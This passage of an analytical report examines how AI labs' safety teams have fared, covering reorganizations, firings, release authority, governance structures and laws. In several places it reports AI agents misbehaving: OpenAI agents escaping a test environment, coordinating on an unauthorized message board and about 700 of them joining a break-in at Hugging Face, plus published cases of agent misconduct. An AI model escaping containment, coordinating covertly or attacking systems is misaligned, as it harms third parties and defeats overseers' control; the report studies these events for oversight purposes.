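Whether the amount spent on safety or its share of total spending matters more depends on the type of safety work. A study of how one model represents a lie needs roughly the same computing power however many customers the lab has. Testing needs more computing power as models gain abilities, and monitoring needs more as people and AI agents use the models more.

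Monitoring of Anthropic's own agents shows how fast that workload can grow. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. One monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and human reviewers receive about 50 of the most urgent. If the number of flagged transcripts rose tenfold and Anthropic doubled the number that people read to 100 a week, reviewers would see a fifth of the share they see now.

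## What has happened to safety teams, lab by lab

A change in a safety team's leader or reporting line is easier to date than a change in its share of computing power. Most of the public record concerns OpenAI because it has reorganized its safety work so often. Much less is public about Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, so a lack of news from them doesn't mean nothing has changed.

### OpenAI in 2024

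Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team had decided to leave by the time the company closed it in May 2024. One of them, Leike, wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. About two weeks later, Holmes suggested in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the change might be sensible.

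Later that month OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical safety decisions across all its projects. Morris (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman had dismantled one safety group and would now lead another with the same task. Altman left the committee in September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). A committee without the chief executive can criticize the chief executive's decisions more freely, though it may hear about them later.

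Some employees wanted more than a committee. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) covered a June open letter from AI company insiders asking for whistleblower protection. Several signers still worked at OpenAI and withheld their names. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that staff could already use an anonymous hotline.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. He thought about 16 remained. That would be a loss of nearly half, but this is one critic's estimate, made after he had left. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish.

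OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for AGI. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that Brundage objected to limits on what he could publish. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

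Two people who left months apart described the same restriction, which makes their accounts more believable. The restriction also fits the theory of strategic contingencies, because communications and lobbying staff deal with uncertainty about regulators and public opinion. If safety researchers lost influence to another department in 2024, it is more likely to have been communications and lobbying than energy.

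In September 2024, Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team at OpenAI. The company closed two safety groups that year and opened two, counting the committee, but the groups were not equivalent. OpenAI had promised Superalignment a fifth of its computing power, while Mission Alignment had seven employees when it closed.

### The chief executive hands over safety

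OpenAI closed Mission Alignment in early 2026 and moved its staff to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's chief futurist. OpenAI called this a routine reorganization at a fast-moving company. Gizmodo thought the team had been Superalignment's successor, but Platformer describes its purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Mission Alignment's closure is therefore weaker evidence about technical safety work than Superalignment's closure.

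Also in February, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The Wall Street Journal reported that month, in a story relayed by the radio station KFGO, that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it fired the executive for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. The executive called the allegation "absolutely false".

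Then, in March, Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. The Information reported that he told staff he wanted to focus on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". Because he named data centres as a reason for handing over safety, this is the most direct evidence available for the fourth step of the argument, that energy and infrastructure work reduces safety teams' influence.

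The change in oversight is limited evidence that energy work weakens safety teams. Altman also mentioned capital and supply chains, which take up executives' time even at labs that only rent computing power. OpenAI was leasing and designing sites, not buying power plants, so the case concerns data centres more than electricity. On the same day, he told staff that OpenAI would wind down its video app, Sora, which employees had complained was using scarce computing power while competition was intensifying. The change in oversight may therefore have been part of a wider effort to do fewer things. Executives also rarely announce that a subject has become less important to them, so the stated reason may be incomplete.

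It is also unclear how much the safety teams lost. Leike had blamed OpenAI's priorities under Altman, and a different manager might have listened to them more. The episode is good evidence that infrastructure can lengthen a safety team's reporting line, but it doesn't show that this changed any of OpenAI's decisions.

### Safety moves into research

OpenAI changed its safety teams' reporting line again in July 2026. Wired's Zeff reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after the company merged its safety and research teams. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

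Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He also said that integrating safety staff into research would give them an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. According to The Next Web, critics say a safety team inside research is less independent and has less leverage to delay or block a product.

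The Tennessee Valley Authority's board defended moving its nuclear safety reviewers in much the same way. OpenAI has one advantage over TVA, which put its reviewers under an executive it had hired to get reactors running. Glaese already led alignment research and can judge a technical warning without help. But she must now weigh safety against research goals, and when the two conflict, she may decide between them before Chen or Altman hears of it.

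The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI, who all reported to Jain.

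In both accounts, different people handle biological and cyber risks, but the accounts disagree about whether those people still form a team. The Next Web complained that no single team now had the whole picture, but if every leader reports to Jain, one person still does. The article also gives a fair argument for the new arrangement, that a central team can file warnings and forget them, while specialists who sit with the engineers see problems sooner. After about five months in charge of Preparedness, Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI. OpenAI still slowed a new model in early August because of its hacking abilities.

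According to that article, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business.

### Departures and a new director

At least four senior people in safety or ethics left OpenAI in July and August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, the ethics head Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Commercial executives who left in the same two months included the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business. TechRadar reported that the data-centre chief, Chris Malone, also left.

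Half of these eight departures came from safety and ethics, which employ a small share of OpenAI's staff. That looks disproportionate, but reporters are more likely to cover a safety leader's exit than an equally senior engineer's. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many senior posts each group has, so outsiders can't compare their departure rates.

The commercial departures seem to have had a different cause. Axios attributed them mainly to strategy, and one of its sources called them an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Simo had been on medical leave.

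Chang (2026) noted in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI staff had already moved to Anthropic. Leike did so in 2024.

Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and the Safety and Security Committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge the company by results they can verify.

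In the same year that OpenAI's safety staff moved further from the chief executive, its board gained a member who thinks disaster could come soon. This could make up for some of the influence the staff lost. The committee chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the committee needs candid information from employees, just as TVA's board did. A month later, whether employees felt free to give it became a public question.

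### The firing of three researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the week before. The company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

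The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

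OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it didn't describe the violations further. Both accounts could be partly true. Researchers can break a real rule while doing useful work, and a company can enforce its rules more strictly against people who cause it trouble. It would help to know exactly what the three shared, and whether OpenAI has fired people in sales or engineering for similar breaches.

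The firings could weaken safety work even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. At TVA's Watts Bar plant, the belief that managers intimidated people was enough to discourage reports of problems. The three researchers wrote that communications about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had similarly chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety.

Nothing in either side's account involves energy or data centres. The dispute is about how much an outside evaluator may learn, and from whom.

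### Anthropic

Public reports on Anthropic describe individual resignations rather than team closures. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left in February 2026 with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". His stated concerns went well beyond Anthropic, so the letter is weak evidence about how the company treated its safety staff.

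Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned on September 8 for a more pointed reason. He left to draw attention to what he considers irresponsible AI development, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). He was criticizing how AI companies behave, and outsiders can learn little from this about whether Anthropic's safety teams have more or less say than before.

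Anthropic also lost Scandinaro to a more senior safety job at OpenAI, but it gained Leike and the others who came from OpenAI. The movement in both directions suggests that safety specialists, like data-centre executives, can often get a better position by changing employers. A safety team can lose a respected leader this way even if the lab's executives support the team as much as before.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

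Google DeepMind grouped much of its safety work into a new AI Safety and Alignment organization in February 2024. That August, the part that works on AGI risk said it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. That made it about 1.9 times as large (1.39 × 1.37) in under two years. These figures measure headcount, not authority, and are more than two years old.

Google's best-known conflict with AI safety or ethics researchers dates from December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, left after a dispute over a research paper. Google said she had resigned, but Gebru said she was fired.

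Meta has broken up such teams more than once. It dissolved its civic integrity team in December 2020, when the company was still called Facebook. Frances Haugen, a member of that team, later released internal documents about the company's handling of harm to users. In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group that builds generative AI products. The company said this would bring them closer to the people developing its core products. Chen gave a similar reason at OpenAI almost three years later.

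Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argued in June 2024 that these cases follow a pattern. A company sets up an idealistic team and prioritizes its work for a while. Executives then lose enthusiasm, commercial incentives take over and funding gradually runs out. When employees speak out, the company dissolves the team in a reorganization and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The pattern fits Meta well but Google DeepMind poorly, since its safety staff is growing. Moreover, Gebru's and Haugen's teams worked on the present harms of AI and social media, which companies may treat differently from the dangers of future models.

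Mentat put SpaceXAI's safety staff at only two or three people. Tech Brew lists the lab among those that lost senior people in February 2026. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin had left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support safety research. There is no sign that the lab ever had a large safety team, so its present weakness in safety may not be a decline.

### What insiders blame

None of the safety staff who left or lost their jobs has publicly blamed energy or data centres. Leike blamed products, Kokotajlo blamed communications and lobbying staff, and Balesni blamed the company's short-term interests. An OpenAI researcher who quit in February 2026 wrote in the New York Times that she had "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could manipulate users.

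The longest account of OpenAI's priorities is an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead. According to Tech Brew's summary, the investigation concluded that OpenAI's founding commitment to safety had collapsed under commercial pressure, and that Altman repeatedly chose to give its safety promises less priority. Amodei's notes call for some caution because he now runs OpenAI's main competitor. Both men left OpenAI before it announced Stargate, so their documents could not have described the project's effects.

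Former employees' silence about energy is some evidence that energy work didn't weaken safety teams, but it isn't conclusive. Safety researchers can see when a product is released over their objections or when someone refuses their request for chips, but they can't easily see how executives divide their time. The only person known to have connected safety oversight with data centres is Altman, who was in the best position to know how he spent his own time.

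People who stayed gave other reasons. Chen cited the speed of training and release, and OpenAI itself cited streamlining. Managers have an interest in making a reorganization sound orderly, and people who leave after a dispute in making it sound like a matter of principle. Despite these different interests, both groups point to the pressure to release products quickly.

### Did the closures come before the building?

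OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, before it announced Stargate in January 2025. If building data centres weakened OpenAI's safety teams, most of the damage should have come after the building began.

The pace of closures did not rise after the Stargate announcement either. OpenAI closed two teams in the 18 months between the founding of Superalignment and the announcement, or one every nine months. In the 23 months since, it has closed Mission Alignment and, if the Financial Times is right, Preparedness, which works out to one every 12 to 23 months. With so few closures, one more or less would change the comparison.

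Counting only closures leaves out important changes in 2026: Altman's handover of oversight, the merger of safety into research and the firing of the three researchers. The period after Stargate looks worse if we also consider reporting lines and retention. But OpenAI was preparing a stock market listing for much of 2026, so we can't separate the effect of infrastructure from that of the listing by dates alone.

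January 2025 is also a late date to start from. News reports in March 2024 already described talks between OpenAI and Microsoft about a data-centre project that could cost $100 billion, so OpenAI's executives may have been spending a lot of time on infrastructure before either of the first two closures. The order of events makes it very unlikely that building and powering OpenAI's own sites caused those closures, but it doesn't rule out that planning them was already a distraction.

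The same test is harder to apply to Google and Meta. Gebru left Google five years before Alphabet agreed to buy Intersect, and Meta split up its Responsible AI team two years before it announced its move into power trading. But both companies were already designing and building their own data centres, the third level of integration, when these events happened. DeepMind's safety staff nearly doubled while Google was at that level, which is good evidence that a company can build its own infrastructure and expand a safety team at the same time.

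### Do labs with more energy work have weaker safety teams?

The table shows each lab's level of integration alongside the evidence on its safety team. The last column is a rough judgment made from outside the labs.

| Lab | Furthest level of integration | Evidence on the safety team | Apparent standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4, owns generation | New safety organization in 2024; rapid growth to that year | Fairly strong |
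| Anthropic | 4, once its generators arrive | Two public resignations in 2026; recruits from OpenAI | Fairly strong |
| SpaceXAI | 4, owns generation | Two or three staff | Very weak |
| OpenAI | 3, designs and builds sites | Three or four closures; reports to research; new expert on the board | Weakened |
| Meta | 3, designs and builds sites | Responsible AI team split up in 2023 | Weak |

Google and SpaceXAI have both gone as far as owning power generation, but their safety teams are very different. If energy work largely determined a safety team's standing, the two teams should have similar standing.

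Google may be a special case, because its AI lab and its energy staff work in separate divisions. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is fairer, because each runs both kinds of work under one leadership team. Anthropic has moved further into energy, but the closures and firings happened at OpenAI. However, the report of Anthropic's generator purchase is less than a month old, and any effect on its safety teams may take much longer to appear.

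Five companies are too few to settle the matter statistically. All five now build or own part of their supply, so the comparison includes no large lab that only rents. Even if the two labs at level 3 had the two strongest safety teams, as the energy explanation predicts, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two labs from five. In fact, both level 3 labs have weak or weakened teams, which is close to the opposite of the prediction.

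Comparing five companies can rule out strong claims. It shows that moving into energy doesn't always weaken a safety team, and that a team can lose its standing without such a move. But the comparison could miss a modest effect present at every one of these labs, such as energy work taking an hour or two a week of a chief executive's attention away from safety.

### How the rival explanations fare

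Commercial growth is the explanation for the closures with the most support from people who were there. It also fits the timing at OpenAI, where the first closures came during the rapid expansion after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The recent work of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also supports this explanation. He told reporters in July 2026 that he had been "very focused" on computing power and models the year before and had since turned to the wider economy built on them. Axios found him meeting more customers than ever. Some of the leadership's attention was therefore moving from infrastructure to sales at about the time OpenAI merged its safety teams into research. By November, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* described a showdown over AI safety in connection with his plans for a new line of business. But growth alone can't explain why Anthropic, whose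 revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, has had no similar series of closures.

OpenAI's preparation for a stock market listing helps explain the changes of summer 2026, but not the safety team closures of 2024. OpenAI described the reorganization of Preparedness as part of streamlining before a listing. Commercial executives left in the same weeks, which suggests that the changes were company-wide.

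Competition is a harder explanation to test. Chen's memo supports it, since OpenAI would have less reason to train and release models so quickly if its rivals weren't doing the same. But all five labs face that pressure, so it can't explain the differences between them unless some leaders give in to it more than others.

Leaders' preferences best explain those differences, including the one between Google and SpaceXAI. Kokotajlo's testimony supports this for OpenAI. He was worried about its culture even before November 2023, when the board fired Altman, soon rehired him and lost three members who had focused on AGI safety. This explanation can fit any outcome, though, because an observer can always infer a leader's preferences from how the safety team fared. It would be more convincing if a lab's treatment of its safety team changed soon after it replaced its chief executive, while its energy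 work and growth continued as before.

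## What authority safety teams hold, and decisions that tested it

If leaders' preferences largely decide how a safety team fares, formal authority matters most when a leader would rather ignore the team. Outsiders can learn from documents who has the authority to stop or delay a release, but it is harder for them to tell which decisions the safety team changed.

### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, safety staff assess a model and executives decide what to do with it. Before each release, a group called the Frontier Red Team looks for abilities that could help cyberattackers (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). The company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk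 assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. In 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer.

These two can't decide alone if Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because its models add little to the dangers that rivals' models already pose. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the company's Risk Report, its regular assessment of those dangers.

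At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders "can approve or reject these recommendations". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, adds that the chief executive or a designee makes the decision. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that the framework did not name the group's members. Agarwal, one of the safety leaders who left in the summer of 2026, was running the group at the time.

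The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, it can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI confirmed and extended this power in an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general. Stokel-Walker writes that the committee can now halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

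| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses the model | Frontier Red Team and other safety staff | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Can block the decision | Board and trust, if the case rests on rivals' risks | Safety and Security Committee |
| Source of that power | Company policy | Agreement with California's attorney general |

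OpenAI's arrangement is formally stronger than Anthropic's because the committee can stop any release and the agreement involves a second party, while Anthropic can rewrite its own policy. But neither company gives its safety team a veto, and OpenAI's committee depends on executives and staff to report problems.

A legal right can also have little effect in practice. OpenAI's board was entitled to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back after four days. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety, so the episode did not test anyone's authority over a release. Still, a committee that halted a model's release over Altman's objections would probably need the support of many employees.

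### The trust and the founders' vote

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people without a financial stake in the company power over its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, traces the idea to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful.

The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker, and the founders control the vote on the other three. Sharma notes that one of the trust's seats requires additional approval. If so, the trust can fill only three seats on its own.

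Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new stock doesn't dilute this voting power. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

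The argument for this arrangement is that investors can't force a release. If safety work makes Anthropic miss a revenue target, unhappy shareholders can sell but can't replace the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that this could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Experts quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) thought this left the company wide leeway to judge its own success.

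However, protecting executives from investors doesn't oblige them to listen to the safety team. Popular AI similarly points out that the structure leaves safety decisions to a small group. The founders are also large investors. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $24 billion on November 30, 2026. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each would still have shares worth nearly $5 billion.

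The trust could in principle take the safety team's side against the founders. Mowshowitz considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the backgrounds of the four current trustees, in global health, national security, central banking and physics, support that view. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not published the trust's details and that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust. Anthropic has since published the trust agreement. But Sharma found that outside shareholders can go to court to enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year. Even if only half of Anthropic's shares counted, that 10% would have cost about $84 billion on November 30.

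In April 2026 the trust gained useful rights to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). None of these gives a safety researcher a direct way to appeal to the trust. Staff can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously, but a researcher who thinks executives made a bad judgment within the rules has no violation to report. The Tennessee Valley Authority's safety reviewers had much the same problem after they lost access to the board.

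So the structure protects the founders' judgment much more than the safety team's, which helps the team as long as the founders agree with it.

### What the law requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Lawfare reports that New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold.

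A developer covered by these duties must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the developer's "internal governance practices". The law doesn't require a particular number of safety staff, a share of computing power for safety work, or anyone's signature on a release.

However, the attorney general can enforce what the developer writes in its framework, seeking up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A lab that wrote a safety officer's veto into its framework would have to honour it, but could remove it later if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

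Anthropic's enforceable commitments may also be in a less familiar document. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its legal obligations. A promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore be voluntary.

SB 53 gives safety staff more direct protection. A developer may not retaliate against employees who manage the risk of critical incidents for reporting a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. This covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so the law might not help a researcher in a dispute like the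 one over OpenAI's three dismissals.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is more specific about people and resources, but signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Companies that sign the chapter must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking serious risks. They must give the people responsible suitable resources, including money, staff and "computational resources", though the code sets no amounts. They promise not to retaliate against workers who report such risks to the authorities.

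The code's rule on responsibilities is directly relevant to the reorganizations at OpenAI. A company can show that it follows the rule partly by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety doesn't seem to fit that description. Neither would Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, if that person is still the chief science officer. Either company may have given the monitoring role to someone else or found another way to comply.

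The EU's AI Act sets the binding duties, and following the code is one way to show compliance with them, so breaking the code is not in itself an offence. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $81 billion, the maximum would be about $2.4 billion. This is a much stronger incentive than California's penalty, but the Commission would probably struggle to prove that a safety team had too few chips.

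Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that requiring labs to publish their safety practices is no longer enough. The research on bank risk officers suggests that requiring labs to give someone a safety title without any authority would not be enough either.

### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic's best-known decision to restrict a model came in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because it considered the model too good at hacking to release to everyone. Those organizations could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

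The company has not said who first proposed the restriction. The Frontier Red Team studies this danger, so safety staff probably supplied much of the evidence. But they could not have cited a rule or threshold that required the restriction, so holding the model back was the executives' choice. Williams and Freund note that the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy adopted in February had dropped its references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal risk category.

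The restriction delayed Anthropic's general sales by about two months. On June 9, the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue it gave up during the delay.

Some researchers doubted Anthropic's motives for restricting Mythos. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* links the restriction to a pattern of dramatic warnings from the company that also advertise how capable its models are. That summer, Anthropic called for a possible pause only days after confidentially filing to go public. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic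 therefore had a good reason to restrict the model, even if the publicity was also useful.

The case is fairly good evidence that safety concerns can change a release at Anthropic, but weaker evidence that the safety team can change one when the founders disagree.

### The promise to pause

Two months before restricting Mythos, Anthropic weakened its main written promise about dangerous models. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

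Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it slowed down while others didn't, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could be very expensive.

Anthropic kept some of its safeguards, including its protections against chemical and biological misuse. Stronger ones, such as security good enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. The company also added regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals it describes as "ambitious but achievable" rather than as firm commitments.

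People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The old policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones, so the promise had always been conditional, but many people had understood it as binding. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quoted an earlier statement that the company would delay AI development "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read an unstated exception into it.

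Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively, because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also suggested additions Anthropic could have made, including a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a minimum would have protected the safety team's resources in a year of very fast growth.

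Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, has long been concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, so this was not simply a case of commercial executives overruling safety staff. The stated reasons for the change were about rivals and incentives, not energy or spending commitments, which supports the competition explanation.

Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, with the latest version effective on July 8 (Anthropic, 2026). Some changes were minor, and others, such as the trust's new powers, strengthened oversight. But a safety team can't rely much on a rule that the company can rewrite several times a year.

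The new policy was tested soon after, on November 10, when Anthropic told investors it had reached the threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A safety document dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest model had not reached the threshold.

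Under version 3.0, reaching this threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. The older policy would have required more, including a written case that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists a further change to this threshold. Anthropic's supporters can reasonably say that the lighter consequences made it easier for the company to be candid, though critics can reply that the announcement was easy because it committed Anthropic to so little.

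The roadmap has had some effect. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for bypassing its chemical and biological safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. A safety team can cite public goals when it asks for staff or chips, though Anthropic sets the goals and judges its own progress.

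### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested OpenAI differently, because the harm had already happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It let METR investigate and in August slowed the release of a new model because of its hacking abilities. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. These were real concessions, since each published case was embarrassing and a slower release could help competitors.

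Safety staff were involved in the response, but it is hard to tell how much they changed it. At least one safety researcher dealt with METR, and OpenAI later fired him in the dispute over sensitive information. Within weeks of the break-in, the company reorganized the people who assess catastrophic risks. It may have been trying to fix a weakness, or it may have been carrying out an existing plan at a bad time.

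There is no public sign that the Safety and Security Committee used its power to halt a release. It may not have needed to, if executives slowed the August model because they expected the committee to object.

Outside pressure has grown since then. In *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the Los Angeles Times reported that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Large damages in such cases would give executives a much stronger reason to listen to safety staff than SB 53's penalties do.

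### A shorter horizon for interpretability

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, announced that it would put less effort into explaining neural networks completely and more into safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete explanation had proved difficult. He said tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were more promising and were already the basis of monitors Anthropic runs, but were not reliable enough to be the main defence.

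Commercial pressure may not be why the safety team moved away from long-term research, though it could look that way. The team itself explained the change and gave a scientific reason for it. People who expect much more powerful AI within a few years also have good reason to prefer work that will be ready in time.

If safety eventually requires a complete understanding of these models, the team will have lost time. The theory of strategic contingencies suggests that the team's influence may grow in the meantime, because Anthropic depends far more on a monitor in daily use than on a research paper.

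### Influence by other routes

Staff who worry about safety can also try to influence a lab without going through its managers. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By Olson's rough count, four leading labs had only about 373 full-time safety staff, so most signers probably worked in other roles. This matters because a lab can ignore its safety team more easily than a large group of its engineers.

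Amodei called for a slowdown about six weeks later. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives as its first reason how fast AI had advanced since the summer. The letter may have made it easier for Amodei to speak out, or both may have been responses to that progress. The second explanation is at least as likely, because Amodei had written about these dangers for years.

Then, in November, Amodei proposed a 60- to 90-day wait before new models help build their successors. Under his plan, a government agency could extend the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait of its own, which it might lengthen later.

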